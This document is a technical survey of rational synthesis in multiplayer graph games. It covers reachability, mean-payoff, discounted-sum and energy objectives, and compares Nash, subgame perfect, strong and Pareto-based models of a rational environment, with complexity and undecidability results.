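At D, everybody's cost is 0. If all gatekeepers let the token pass, the shortest-path game begins. Each gatekeeper's cost is then its final total, or infinity if the token never reaches the target. The system's only target is D and the threshold is 0, so the system fails on every play that enters the shortest-path game.

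A play that enters the game is an equilibrium outcome exactly when every total ends at or below zero. If some total ends above zero, or the token never reaches the target, a gatekeeper could have lowered its cost to 0 by using the exit. Otherwise, nobody gains by leaving. The system therefore has a solution exactly when Adam can prevent Eve from winning, and no algorithm can decide whether he can.

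With the four totals above, the environment has five players. It always has an equilibrium response in which all gatekeepers plan to use the exit. If only the first gatekeeper changes its plan, the second gatekeeper sends the token to D, and the first one's cost is still 0. Requiring an equilibrium to exist would therefore not change the answer.

The proof does not cover an environment with only two players. There would then be only one gatekeeper, and the shortest-path game would have only one total. An algorithm can solve shortest-path games with one total, even with negative weights.

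### Preferences that compare two plays

A cost assigns a number to each play, and players compare the numbers. *Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations* (Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin, 2025) uses a more general model, in which a finite automaton compares two plays directly. The automaton reads the plays side by side, one vertex of each at a time. Its states carry numbers, and the numbers that occur infinitely often determine whether it accepts. The player prefers the second play to the first if the automaton accepts the pair. Such a preference is called ω-automatic.

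If every edge has weight 1, a small automaton can compare the reachability costs of two plays without storing a number. It reads both plays until one reaches the target, and accepts if the second play gets there first. For example, if one play reaches the target after three steps and the other after five, the comparison is settled after three steps.

Other preferences are less familiar. A player may want to reach its target eventually, but as late as possible. Such a player has no best play if it can loop before the target, just like a player with a loop of weight −1. A player may also prefer target B to target C only if the play has visited A first. *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (2026) even allows inconsistent preferences. For example, a player may prefer y to x, z to y and x to z when cost, performance and reliability conflict.

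Cooperative synthesis is PSPACE-complete for these preferences. As with coalition values, it is enough to look for a single suitable play π. A play π is an equilibrium outcome for some system strategy if, for every environment player i, the others can follow π and respond to any deviation by player i so that player i never prefers the resulting play to π. An alternating automaton can check this while it reads π. When the others move, it requires some choice to lead to acceptance, and when player i moves, it requires every choice to do so. It runs player i's preference automaton on π and on each possible deviation. For each player, its size is proportional to |V|² times the size of that player's preference automaton, and polynomial space is enough to decide whether it accepts some play.

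### How the system can encode a tile puzzle

Non-cooperative synthesis is undecidable for these preferences, even with one environment player. The proof in *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* uses the tile puzzle from the previous section, where the top and bottom words of an infinite row of tiles have to match.

Suppose the only tiles are A, with 0 on top and 01 below, and B, with 10 on top and 01 below. The row A B B B … is a solution because the top reads 0 10 10 10 … and the bottom reads 01 01 01 01 …, and both are the word 010101….

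In the game, the environment player can stop the system after any tile it lays, on the top or on the bottom. If it stops the system on the top, for example, the play first goes through the letters on top of the current tile, and the system then chooses all the letters that follow. The environment player's preferences form a chain:

| Current play | Preferred play | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| never stop | stop on top at tile 1 | none |
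| stop on top at tile k + 1 | stop on top at tile k | the second word is the top of tile k followed by the first word |
| stop on top at tile 1 | stop on the bottom at tile 1 | the two words are equal |
| stop on the bottom at tile k | stop on the bottom at tile k + 1 | the first word is the bottom of tile k followed by the second word |

In the example, stopping on top at tile 2 gives the word 101010…. Putting the 0 from the top of tile 1 in front of it gives 010101…, the word for stopping on top at tile 1. The environment player therefore prefers to stop on top at tile 1. Stopping on the bottom at tile 1 is better for it, stopping on the bottom at tile 2 is better still, and each later tile improves on the one before. No play is best, so there is no equilibrium response.

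If any condition in the chain fails, the play on the left of its row has no preferred alternative and becomes an equilibrium outcome. Every outcome is unacceptable to the system, so a solution must satisfy all the conditions. Together, the conditions ensure that the letters after each stop continue the sequence of tiles correctly and that the complete top and bottom words are equal, so the sequence solves the puzzle.

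The two words are offset by at most the length of one tile, so the automaton can check each condition by storing only a few letters at a time. But the words are infinite, so a comparison between two branches can determine infinitely many of the system's choices.

Requiring an equilibrium response to exist does not make the problem decidable here either. The paper adds a separate option at the start that lets the system choose a good ending for itself. The environment player does not compare this ending with any other play, so choosing it is always an equilibrium response. The system must still ensure that the tile part contains no other equilibrium outcome.

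In a stronger version of the puzzle, a particular tile must also appear infinitely often in the row. The first row of the table then applies only if that tile appears infinitely often. This makes the problem Σ¹₁-hard, which is harder than the halting problem, so no algorithm can list all the solvable instances.

Some solvable instances have only solutions that need infinite memory. Verifying a given finite-memory strategy is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm could go through all finite-state machines and list every instance that one of them solves. If every solvable instance had a finite-memory solution, this algorithm would list all solvable instances, which no algorithm can do. By contrast, *Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations* shows that whenever a game of this kind has an equilibrium, it has one in which every player uses finite memory.

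### Why these results leave the original problem open

For bounded aims, the algorithm relies on one fixed bound per player. Minimising players may have no such bound. Suppose player 1, whose cost is always 0, sends the token to one of two vertices, A or B. Player 2 then chooses between two endings, both of which are targets for it:

| Vertex | Player 2's cost at the ending that suits the system | Player 2's cost at the other ending |
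|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 4 |

If player 2 minimises its cost, it always chooses the ending that suits the system. For a player with a bound to do the same, the bound would have to be 2 at A and 4 at B. No single bound works at both vertices, because player 2 misses a bound of 2 at both endings of B and meets a bound of 4 at both endings of A. Trying different bounds can therefore prove that a solution exists for a minimising environment, but not that none exists. An algorithm that kept exact costs would need a computable cap on them, and nobody has found one.

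The undecidability proof for negative weights stores the machine's counters in the cost totals, so the totals must be able to go down as well as up. With non-negative weights and limits, the multidimensional shortest-path game is only PSPACE-complete, because a total that has passed its limit can never fall back below it. Adding a constant to every weight to make them all positive doesn't preserve the game, because it raises the cost of long plays more than that of short ones. A proof of undecidability for non-negative weights would have to store the counters in some other way, perhaps in the difference between a player's costs on two branches, but no such encoding is known.

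The tile proof uses preferences that no cost can express. Each play has at most one alternative that the player may prefer, and whether the player prefers it depends on every letter of two infinite words. A player minimising a cost prefers any play with a lower cost, so breaking one link in a chain of plays would not stop the player from switching to a play further along.

The automata also cannot express all reachability costs. Suppose one of two plays collects weight 1 on each of its first n steps and then nothing for m steps, while the other does the reverse. To compare them, an automaton would have to store n, which can be arbitrarily large. The general class therefore includes reachability games with unit weights but not all games with non-negative weights.

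*An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* suggests looking for decidable cases among the ω-recognizable preferences, which sort plays into finitely many classes and compare only the classes. Bounded aims are ω-recognizable, with one class for plays that meet the bound and another for plays that miss it. A player that minimises its cost may have to distinguish infinitely many costs, so a decision procedure for ω-recognizable preferences would not by itself solve the original problem.

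## Costs other than the price of reaching a target

A reachability cost measures the total cost a player incurs before reaching a target. Many systems run forever, and their owners may judge them by other measures. Brice illustrates three with a solar plant that makes hydrogen. One owner may look at the plant's average output over the long run (mean payoff), since sunny weeks make up for pauses. Another may trust later output less and so give more weight to early output (discounted sum). If a robot comes to the plant to refuel, the tank must never run empty (energy). These objectives use rewards instead of costs, so a threshold is a lower bound on what the system gets.

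### Long-run averages

In a mean-payoff game, every edge carries a reward for each player, which may be negative. Player i's payoff on a play π is its long-run average reward

MPᵢ(π) = lim inf as n → ∞ of (1/n) · (wᵢ(π₀, π₁) + … + wᵢ(πₙ₋₁, πₙ)).

The lower limit is necessary because the averages may keep oscillating. No finite beginning of the play affects the result.

Filiot and colleagues studied these games with one environment player. This player may have no best response, as in Brice's example of rewarded delay. In Filiot and colleagues' example, the environment player goes round a loop k times and then hands the token to the system. The system then forever repeats a pattern of k moves that each give the environment player 2, followed by one that gives it 1. The environment player's average is (2k + 1)/(k + 1), which is 1.5 for k = 1 and 1.9 for k = 9. One more lap always raises the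 average, but looping forever gives 0. If the system uses finite memory, the environment player does have a best response, because it can pick the best cycle in the product of the arena and the system's machine.

The definition of the system's value therefore uses near-best responses. A response is ε-best if switching to any other response would gain the environment player less than ε. The adversarial Stackelberg value is

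ASV = sup over σ₀ and ε > 0 of inf over ε-best responses σ₁ of MP₀(σ₀, σ₁).

The system announces σ₀ and gets its worst average over all responses that are close enough to the best, where "close enough" may be as strict as we like.

The system can sometimes approach this value without reaching it. In the following arena, modelled on an example by Filiot and colleagues, the environment player owns v₀, where play starts, and the system owns v₁.

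| Edge | Reward for the system | Reward for the environment player |
|---|---|---|
| v₀ to v₁ | 1 | 1 |
| v₁ to v₀ | 1 | 1 |
| v₁ to v₁ | 0 | 2 |
| v₀ to v₂ | 0 | 1 |
| v₂ to v₂ | 0 | 1 |

If the system always returns to v₀, both players can have an average of 1. But the environment player also gets 1 at v₂, where the system gets 0. To keep the environment player away from v₂, the system must give it an average above 1. Suppose the system announces that it will use the loop at v₁ once, then return to v₀ k times, and repeat this forever. Each repetition takes 2k + 1 edges, over which the system collects 2k and the environment player collects 2k + 2. The environment player's average is above 1, so it stays away from v₂. With k = 50, the system's average is 100/101, about 0.99.

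The system can guarantee every threshold below 1 but not 1, so "at least c" and "more than c" are different questions here. Every edge between v₀ and v₁ gives the two players a total payoff of 2, so if the system averages 1, the environment player averages at most 1 and v₂ is just as good for it. The system also needs more and more memory as the threshold approaches 1. Both of its memoryless strategies guarantee only 0, because always looping gives it a payoff of 0 and always returning makes v₂ just as good for the environment player.

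### A short proof that the value exceeds a threshold

The problem of deciding whether ASV > c holds is in NP. As with reachability costs, a solution consists of a play that both players follow and a response to every deviation from it. Filiot and colleagues call a vertex (c, d)-bad if the environment player can force an average of at most c for the system and at least d for itself from that vertex. A witness is a play that gives the system an average of more than c and the environment player some average d, and visits no (c, d)-bad vertex.

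The system announces that it will follow the witness. If the environment player leaves, the system switches to a strategy that guarantees that either the system gets more than c or the environment player gets less than d. Such a strategy exists because the vertex is not bad and, in these games, whenever one side cannot force a result, the other side can prevent it. So if the environment player gets d or more by leaving, the system still gets more than c. Filiot and colleagues also prove the converse, that a witness exists whenever ASV > c.

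In the example with c = 0.9, a play that spends 5% of its steps in the loop at v₁ gives the system an average of 0.95 and the environment player 1.05. This play is a witness, because the environment player gets only 1 at v₂ and the system can hold that player to 1 between v₀ and v₁. The play that never uses the loop gives both players 1, which is higher for the system, but it is not a witness, because the environment player can move from v₀ to v₂, which makes v₀ (0.9, 1)-bad.

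Witnesses are infinite, but they have short descriptions. Every play eventually stays in a part of the graph where each vertex can be reached from every other, and its averages depend on how it divides its time among the simple cycles there. If we plot each cycle's averages as a point in the plane, the mixtures of cycles fill a polygon. Any point of the polygon lies in a triangle whose corners are three of the cycles' points. If the triangle contains a point whose first coordinate is above c and whose second is at least d, so does one of its sides, because we can move up and to the right from that point until we reach a side. Two cycles are therefore enough. In the example, the two cycles are the loop, with averages (0, 2), and the round trip between v₀ and v₁, with averages (1, 1).

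An NP algorithm guesses the two cycles, their proportions, the paths that connect them, and a memoryless reply at each vertex on the way. The play alternates between the cycles for longer and longer stretches, so the connecting paths do not affect the averages in the limit. Filiot and colleagues also show how to compute the exact value.

### Inexact rewards and imperfect responses

A strategy may look good only because the model is assumed to be exact. Balachander, Guha and Raskin (2020), in *Fragility and Robustness in Mean-payoff Adversarial Stackelberg Games*, give an example in which the system announces L or R. After L, the environment player chooses between an option that gives both players 10 and one that gives the environment player 9 and the system 0. Announcing L is therefore worth 10 to the system, and announcing R is worth 8. But if the environment player's true rewards for the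 two options after L are 9.45 and 9.55, it takes the second option and the system gets 0.

In a zero-sum game, errors smaller than δ in the rewards reduce what a strategy guarantees by at most δ, but the loss can be arbitrarily large when the environment has its own objectives.

Balachander and colleagues therefore keep ε fixed and require the system to do well against every ε-best response. If a strategy guarantees more than c against all (2δ + ε)-best responses in the model, it guarantees more than c − δ against all ε-best responses in every game whose rewards differ from the model's by less than δ. The margin includes 2δ because errors may lower the best response's average by almost δ and raise another response's average by almost δ. For δ = 0.6, the system has to consider responses within 1.2 of the best. L is then worth 0, and R is still worth 8.

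A system that is protected against errors in the rewards may not be protected against careless responses by the environment player. Suppose one loop gives the system a payoff of 1,000 and the environment player a payoff of 2, and everything else gives both 0. Errors below 1 in the rewards cannot make another cycle better for the environment player than this loop. But an environment player that tolerates a loss of 0.1 can spend almost 5% of its time elsewhere, which reduces the system's payoff by almost 50.

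With ε fixed, the system can also always achieve its best value exactly, although it may need infinite memory. In the arena with v₀, v₁ and v₂, the value for ε = 0.1 is 0.9. The system announces two loops for every nine returns, which gives it an average of 0.9 and the environment player an average of 1.1. Moving to v₂ would lower the environment player's average by exactly 0.1, so it is not an ε-best response. The strict threshold problem is still in NP for a fixed ε.

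### Discounted sums

With a discount factor λ between 0 and 1, a player's payoff is

w(π₀, π₁) + λ · w(π₁, π₂) + λ² · w(π₂, π₃) + …

For λ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for about 35% of its original value. Because distant rewards hardly matter, a single environment player always has a best response.

The threshold question is nevertheless hard, because it contains a puzzle about infinite sums. The target discounted-sum problem gives rational numbers a, b, t and λ, and asks whether some infinite sequence u₀, u₁, u₂, … of a's and b's satisfies

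u₀ + λu₁ + λ²u₂ + … = t.

Let a = 0 and b = 1. For λ = 1/2, every target t between 0 and 2 is possible, because the sequence is t written in binary. For λ = 1/3, sequences that start with 0 sum to at most 1/2 and those that start with 1 sum to at least 1, so t = 3/4 is impossible. For λ = 2/3, the two ranges overlap, and a target between 1 and 2 can be reached with either first term. The target 3/2 is possible for this λ, but only with a sequence that no finite-state machine can produce. When Brice completed the thesis in 2025, nobody knew whether the general problem is decidable.

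Filiot and colleagues reduce this problem to cooperative synthesis. The environment player chooses between an exit and a vertex where the system picks an infinite sequence of a's and b's with sum T. Measured from the second step on, the payoffs to the system and the environment player are T and −T for the sequence, and t − 1 and −t for the exit. With threshold t, the system needs T to be at least t, and the environment player enters the vertex only if T is at most t. So the system succeeds exactly when it can produce a sequence with sum t.

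This argument bounds the sum from both sides, as in the subset-sum arena, but it fails for non-cooperative synthesis with one environment player because that player is indifferent when T = t and may take the exit. Making the exit slightly worse by a fixed amount solved this problem earlier, but here it would accept wrong sums because discounted sums can be arbitrarily close together. Filiot and colleagues left the exact threshold problem open for both versions.

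An approximate version, the gap problem, has been solved. Given a threshold c and a tolerance ε, the algorithm must answer "yes" if the value is above c + ε and "no" if it is below c − ε. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable. If W is the largest absolute reward and λ is the discount factor, the rewards after step N contribute at most λᴺW/(1 − λ). For λ = 0.9, W = 1 and ε = 0.1, this bound is less than ε/2 from N = 51 onwards.

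The system can therefore follow any good strategy for N steps and then simplify it:

- If the history so far is the beginning of a best response to the original strategy, the system now helps the environment player to get as much as possible.
- Otherwise, it holds the environment player to as little as possible.

The system's strategy can be simplified so that the environment player's best responses still begin the same way and the system loses less than ε. The simplified strategy needs only bounded memory, so an algorithm can try all strategies of that size. The gap problem is still NP-hard, by a reduction from the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two parts with equal sums.

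### Several environment players

For larger environments, Brice uses a reduction that takes any game and adds a system that owns no vertex. The system then has nothing to announce, so non-cooperative synthesis amounts to deciding whether every Nash equilibrium of the original game gives the system more than a threshold t. Synthesis and verification are therefore both at least as hard as this decision problem.

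| Objective | Verifying a given finite-memory strategy | Synthesis with several environment players |
|---|---|---|
| Mean payoff | coNP-complete | open |
| Discounted sum | at least as hard as the target problem | at least as hard as the target problem |
| Energy | undecidable | undecidable |

With discounted sums, two environment players are enough. A gatekeeper moves first and can take an exit that gives it a payoff of t and the system t + 1. If it passes, a second player, whose payoff is always 0, picks an infinite sequence of a's and b's, and the system and the gatekeeper each receive the sequence's discounted sum T. Passing is an equilibrium outcome only if T is at least t, and the system fails to get more than t only if T is at most t. An equilibrium in which the system fails to get more than t therefore exists exactly when some sequence has the sum t.

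For discounted sums, a procedure can confirm every positive instance of the verification problem. If a payoff is wrong or a player has a profitable deviation, the procedure can detect this from a long enough finite part of the play, because later rewards are too small to reverse it. The procedure may run forever on negative instances, because it would have to establish that two infinite sums are exactly equal.

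In an energy game, each player has an energy level that starts at 0 and changes by the reward on each edge. A player loses if its level ever drops below 0. This is a win-or-lose objective, but the levels can grow without bound, so they can store the counters of a two-counter machine, much like cost totals with negative weights. In Brice's proof, each counter has two players, which we can call its keeper and its checker. Both have an energy level equal to the counter. The game works as follows:

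- When the machine adds 1 to a counter, its keeper and checker each gain 1.
- When the machine tests a counter, the keeper either subtracts 1 or declares that the counter is zero.
- After such a declaration, the checker can accept it or pay 1 unit of energy to leave for a safe vertex.
- If the machine halts, the system and both checkers lose.

A keeper that subtracts from zero loses, so it would do better by looping at the start forever. If a keeper falsely declares zero on a play that halts, the checker has energy left over and does better by leaving. So the system loses in some equilibrium exactly when a correct run of the machine halts, which is undecidable. The proof uses four environment players, and the system never moves.

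For mean payoff, Brice lists the decidability of synthesis as an open problem, even when the system is limited to finite memory. With that limit, the search through finite-state machines at least finds a solution whenever one exists.

### Degrees of satisfaction

Temporal-logic goals can also be satisfied to different degrees. *Synthesis of Controllable Nash Equilibria in Quantitative Objective Games* (Almagor, Kupferman and Perelli, 2018) uses a logic in which every formula has a value between 0 and 1 on each play. One of its formulas describes a server that should grant every request immediately and keep the grant for two steps. A request served this way has value 1, one granted immediately but for only one step has value 2/3, and one granted a step late has value 1/3. The value of the play is the lowest value among its requests.

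All players move simultaneously. Their strategies are deterministic and may depend on the whole history. The designer may control several agents, and sets a minimum for each agent's value and for an overall utility, such as the average over all players. Cooperative synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete in this model, and non-cooperative synthesis is in 3EXPTIME.

These degrees don't cause the difficulties that costs do, because a formula has only finitely many possible values. For any threshold t, an ordinary formula can express "the value is at least t", so the problem becomes one about win-or-lose aims. Almagor and colleagues' bound for non-cooperative synthesis matches that of the 2014 algorithm for such aims. Kupferman and Shenwald's faster algorithm is for formulas that are either true or false.

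The non-cooperative result can be far worse than the cooperative one. Suppose each of k players controls one switch. Players 1 to k − 1 each want their own switch on and player k's off. Player k wants either its own switch on or all the others on. Satisfying player k adds 0.01 to the total utility, and satisfying all the others adds 0.99. If only player k's switch is off, everybody is satisfied and the utility is 1. If only player k's switch is on, no player can gain by changing only their own switch, but the utility is 0.01. Reducing player k's share of the total makes the ratio between the two utilities as large as we like.

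### Chance and randomised strategies

*Non-cooperative rational synthesis problem for probabilistic strategies* uses a turn-based game in which the next edge from some vertices is chosen at random with fixed probabilities. Each player has a win-or-lose objective, and its payoff is its probability of winning. The system must win with probability at least μ in every equilibrium response.

Randomising can help the system. In one example, player 1 moves first, then player 2, then the system. Either environment player can leave, which makes the system lose. Player 1 wins with probability 1/4 if it leaves, and player 2 with probability 1/3. If both stay, the system wins and chooses which one of them wins with it. If the system always favours the same player, the other one leaves. If it tosses a fair coin, each player wins with probability 1/2 by staying, so both stay and the system wins with certainty.

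The system can also do worse when the environment randomises. Suppose players 1 and 2 can each leave for an exit where they win with probability 1/2 and the system wins with certainty. If both stay, the system loses and player 3 decides which of them wins. If player 3 must choose deterministically, the player who would lose prefers to leave. If player 3 tosses a fair coin, neither player gains by leaving, so staying is an equilibrium in which the system loses.

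The results therefore depend on which strategies each side may use. A stationary strategy assigns fixed probabilities to the edges at each vertex, and a positional strategy is a stationary one without randomisation.

| Strategies | System's winning probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| stationary for all players | at least μ | triple-exponential time |
| stationary for the system, positional for the environment | at least μ | exponential space |
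| deterministic, based on the last m vertices, with m proportional to the number of vertices | at least μ | exponential space |
| finite-memory or unrestricted, with or without randomisation | more than μ | undecidable |
| finite-memory or unrestricted, with or without randomisation | at least μ | open in 2024 |

The first three results hold for Muller objectives. For the third row, the abstract states exponential time, but the proof gives exponential space. For stationary strategies, the algorithm treats the unknown probabilities as real variables and writes the problem as a formula. The formula is true if there are probabilities for the system such that, for all probabilities of the environment players, either one of those players can improve or the system wins with probability at least μ. The formula is exponentially long, and deciding whether it is true takes double-exponential time in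 its length.

The undecidability proof holds even when each player only wants to reach certain final vertices. Like Brice's reduction, it adds a system that owns no vertex. This system wins exactly when a chosen player of the original game loses. The system therefore wins with probability more than 1 − μ in every equilibrium exactly when no equilibrium lets the chosen player win with probability at least μ. Ummels and Wojtczak had already proved that no algorithm can decide whether there is an equilibrium in which a given player wins with probability at least μ. The negation of "at least μ" is a strict inequality, so this argument does not prove undecidability for the version in which the system only has to win with probability at least μ.

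## Other accounts of a rational environment

Nash equilibrium is only one way to describe a rational environment. In games on graphs, its well-known weakness is that it allows non-credible, or empty, threats. An environment player may plan moves that would raise its own cost, as long as the play never reaches the point where it would have to make them. Such plans can still stop other players from deviating.

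### A threat nobody would carry out

In the following arena, the system has no choices. Player 1 moves first and can either stop at D or pass the token to player 2, who then chooses between G and P.

| Ending | System's cost | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (player 1 stops) | ∞ | 2 | ∞ |
| G (player 2's choice) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P (player 2's choice) | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |

Stopping at D is an equilibrium outcome if player 2 plans to move to P. Passing would then raise player 1's cost from 2 to infinity, and player 2 cannot gain by changing its plan because it never gets the token. If play stops at D, the system never reaches its target, so non-cooperative synthesis has no solution for any threshold.

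But if player 1 did pass, player 2 would have to accept an infinite cost to carry out its threat, instead of a cost of 1 at G. If player 1 expects player 2 to act in its own interest at that point, player 1 passes, and all three players have a cost of 1. In the document-signing example, Barthélémy's plan to refuse is the same kind of empty threat.

### Subgame perfect equilibrium

A subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring an equilibrium after every history, including those that the players' own strategies never produce. For a history h, let h·σ be the play that begins with h and continues as the profile σ prescribes. A response to the system's strategy σ₀ is subgame perfect if

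costᵢ(h·σ) ≤ costᵢ(h·(τᵢ, σ₋ᵢ))

for every history h consistent with σ₀, every environment player i and every strategy τᵢ. If h is just the starting vertex, this is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. In the example, the history in which player 1 has passed forces player 2 to plan the move to G, and player 1 then prefers to pass. G is the only outcome left, and the system achieves the threshold 1.

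The condition again leaves out the system, whose threats are binding and therefore not empty.

With a single environment player, the new condition changes nothing, because no other environment player can threaten that player. Its minimum-cost play is still a minimum-cost continuation from every point in the play, and it can plan a best continuation after every other history. Every equilibrium outcome is therefore also a subgame perfect outcome, so the problem is NP-complete under both definitions.

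The EXPTIME-hardness result for two environment players and costs also carries over. In the countdown arena, player 2 moves only once, at the start, and player 1's cost is always 0, so neither can make an empty threat.

Brihaye and colleagues note that reachability games always have a subgame perfect equilibrium, with or without costs. Games with other preferences may not have one. As an example, Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues (2026), in *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations*, recall a game in which two players pass a token to each other until one of them leaves. Player 1's best outcome is that player 2 leaves, and the worst is that nobody does. Player 2's best outcome is that nobody leaves, and the worst is that player 1 does.

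If player 1 plans to leave at some point, player 2 leaves just before then, so player 1 does better by waiting. But if player 1 waits forever, player 2 never leaves, and player 1 would rather leave. So no strategy profile is an equilibrium after every history, although the game has a Nash equilibrium in which player 1 leaves at once and player 2 plans never to leave.

### Two provers and a challenger

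In 2025, Bruyère, Raskin and colleagues, in *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for SPEs and ω-Regular Objectives*, gave a procedure for synthesis against all subgame perfect responses ("SPE" stands for subgame perfect equilibrium). It covers win-or-lose aims, not costs. The procedure translates the problem into a game in which two provers try to show that the system has a solution and a challenger tries to refute them. Together they build a play in the original arena:

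1. The challenger predicts which players will win. The prediction must say that the system loses.
2. At the system's vertices, Prover 1 chooses the next edge.
3. At an environment player's vertex, the challenger proposes an edge. Prover 2 accepts it or makes the owner deviate to another edge.
4. After a deviation, the challenger may revise the prediction, but it may not change the deviating player from a loser to a winner.

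If Prover 2 eventually accepts every proposal, the provers win exactly when the challenger's final prediction is wrong. If Prover 2 makes only one player deviate infinitely often, the provers win if that player wins even though the challenger keeps predicting that it will lose. If two or more players deviate infinitely often, the challenger wins, because an equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by one player at a time.

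The challenger's proposals together form a complete response to the system's strategy. If the response is subgame perfect but the system still wins, Prover 2 accepts every proposal and the prediction is wrong. If the response is not subgame perfect, Prover 2 can steer the play to a history after which some player has a better strategy, and expose the flaw there.

We can see this in the arena with D, G and P if we drop the costs and make D nobody's target. If D were still a target of player 1, player 1 would win by stopping and have no reason to pass. The challenger proposes D and predicts that everybody loses. Prover 2 makes player 1 pass instead, and the challenger must keep predicting that player 1 loses.

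If the challenger now proposes G, player 1 wins there and the prediction is wrong. If it proposes P, it must predict that player 2 loses, so Prover 2 makes player 2 deviate to G. Player 2 wins at G, and the challenger cannot change its prediction for player 2. The provers win in both cases. For a Nash equilibrium, the challenger would only have to show that player 1 gains nothing by passing, and moving to P would be enough.

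### What the first prover must not see

Prover 1 represents a strategy that the system has announced and cannot adapt, so it must make the same move after the same history, whether the token got there by a proposal or a deviation. Another small arena shows what would go wrong without this requirement.

| Vertex | Owner | Edges lead to | Target of |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ (start) | player 1 | a, b | nobody |
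| a | system | a | nobody |
| b | system | r, s | nobody |
| r | system | r | player 1 |
| s | system | s | system |

The system has no solution here. If it announces r, player 1 goes to b and wins, and the system loses. If it announces s, player 1 loses wherever it goes, so it may go to a, where the system loses too.

A Prover 1 that could see everything would win nonetheless. When the challenger proposes a, Prover 2 makes player 1 deviate to b, and Prover 1 moves to r to reward the deviation. When the challenger proposes b, Prover 1 moves to s, where the system wins. Prover 1 would then be using two different strategies after the same history. Bruyère and colleagues prevent this by letting Prover 1 see only the vertices and the moves actually made. It does not see the challenger's proposals and predictions, or whether Prover 2 accepted.

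Games with several players and hidden information are undecidable in general, but in this one only Prover 1 lacks information. The procedure merges the two provers into one who sees as little as Prover 1. At Prover 2's turns, the merged prover chooses a reaction for each position the play might be in. A further construction tracks the positions that the merged prover cannot tell apart. The result is an ordinary zero-sum parity game.

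For parity objectives, the procedure takes time exponential in the number of vertices and the size of the objectives, and doubly exponential in the number of players. The problem is therefore in 2EXPTIME, and it is PSPACE-hard. For a fixed number of players, it is in EXPTIME and is NP-hard and coNP-hard. With reachability objectives and a fixed number of players, it can be solved in polynomial time, as it can under Nash equilibrium. The earlier translation into Strategy Logic needed triply exponential time even for a fixed number of players.

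These bounds do not extend to costs, because the challenger would have to predict numbers with no known upper limit. When each player either wins or loses, a prediction about t + 1 players has only 2ᵗ⁺¹ possible values, so the game remains finite. The procedure does apply to environment players with bounded aims, because those become win-or-lose aims in the extended arena.

### Coalitions

Nash equilibrium also does not account for deviations that several players make together. According to *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026), Aumann introduced strong equilibrium in 1959 to address this. In a strong equilibrium, no group of players can change strategies together so that every member gains. For synthesis, the groups contain only environment players.

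The equilibrium at D is not strong, because if player 1 passes and player 2 moves to G, player 1's cost falls from 2 to 1 and player 2's from infinity to 1. But strong equilibrium does not remove all empty threats. Suppose the costs, with player 1's first, are (1, 0) if player 1 stops, and player 2 chooses between (0, 1) and (2, 2) if player 1 passes. Player 2 can threaten to choose (2, 2) to make player 1 stop. This equilibrium is strong, because player 2 would lose by joining any deviation, but it is not subgame perfect, because player 2 would choose (0, 1) if it had to move.

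Strong equilibria may also fail to exist. Here is a third set of costs for the same kind of arena:

| Ending | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost |
|---|---|---|
| stop (player 1's choice) | 2 | 2 |
| share (player 2's choice) | 1 | 1 |
| take (player 2's choice) | 3 | 0 |

Player 2 would take if it could, so player 1 stops. Stopping is the only Nash equilibrium outcome, and it is also subgame perfect. It is not a strong equilibrium outcome, because both players would gain by agreeing on "share". That agreement would not be stable, since player 2 would gain by taking instead. The arena has no strong equilibrium, so any system strategy would count as a solution, as in the earlier games without an equilibrium response.

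*Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* (2015) reports that critics find strong Nash equilibrium too demanding, because such equilibria often do not exist and because the definition allows the players unlimited private communication. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* avoids the first problem by looking for the strategy profile that minimizes the largest average gain any coalition could get by deviating.

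For protocols between agents who distrust each other, Brice proposes strong secure equilibrium, in which no coalition can harm an outsider without also harming one of its own members. In the motivating example, Adélaïde, Barthélémy and Capucine exchange items forever, and each acts as go-between for the other two. If Capucine helps Adélaïde cheat Barthélémy, he stops dealing with both of them. Adélaïde profits, but Capucine only loses a trading partner, so she has no reason to help. For parity objectives, deciding whether a strong secure equilibrium with a given set of winners exists is PSPACE-complete.

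### Which guarantees carry over

Every subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, and so is every strong Nash equilibrium, since a single player counts as a group. So if a system strategy meets its threshold in every Nash equilibrium response, it also does so in every subgame perfect response and every strong Nash response.

The converse fails in the arena with D, G and P. G is the only subgame perfect outcome and the only strong outcome, so the threshold 1 is achievable under both definitions, but no threshold is achievable under Nash equilibrium. In cooperative synthesis the implication is reversed, because a subgame perfect response that suits the system is also a Nash response, while a Nash response that suits the system may depend on an empty threat and so not be subgame perfect.

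The argument does not cover strong secure equilibria, because they need not be Nash equilibria. Brice's definition allows a player not to lower its own cost even when it could do so without harming anybody.

### One agent with several goals

A different approach treats the environment as one agent that controls all the environment's vertices and has several targets. Each play gives the environment a tuple of costs, one for each target. Given the system's strategy, a play is Pareto-optimal if no other play consistent with that strategy has a cost that is no higher for every target and lower for at least one. The system must keep its own cost at most c on every Pareto-optimal play.

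In the arena with D, G and P, the environment's cost tuples are (2, ∞), (1, 1) and (∞, ∞). Only G is Pareto-optimal, so this approach gives the same result as subgame perfection. In the arena with "share" and "take", by contrast, "stop" is the only Nash equilibrium outcome and the only ending that is not Pareto-optimal. If the system's only target is at "stop", the system succeeds against a Nash environment and fails against a Pareto-optimal one. If its targets are at the other two endings, the reverse is true. A solution for one kind of environment therefore need not work against the other.

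The system can sometimes make an unwelcome play irrational by delaying it. *Stackelberg-Pareto Synthesis with Quantitative Reachability Objectives* (Brihaye, Bruyère and Reghem, 2023) gives an example with three environment targets. One play has cost (4, ∞, 7) for the environment and is acceptable to the system. Another has cost (3, ∞, ∞), and the system never reaches its target in that play. Neither tuple is better than the other, so both plays are Pareto-optimal.

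If the system first goes around a loop of weight 1, the second tuple becomes (4, ∞, ∞). This is worse than the first tuple, so the environment no longer has a reason to choose that play. The system needs memory to record that it has gone around the loop. If all weights are zero, going around the loop changes nothing, and the system has no solution.

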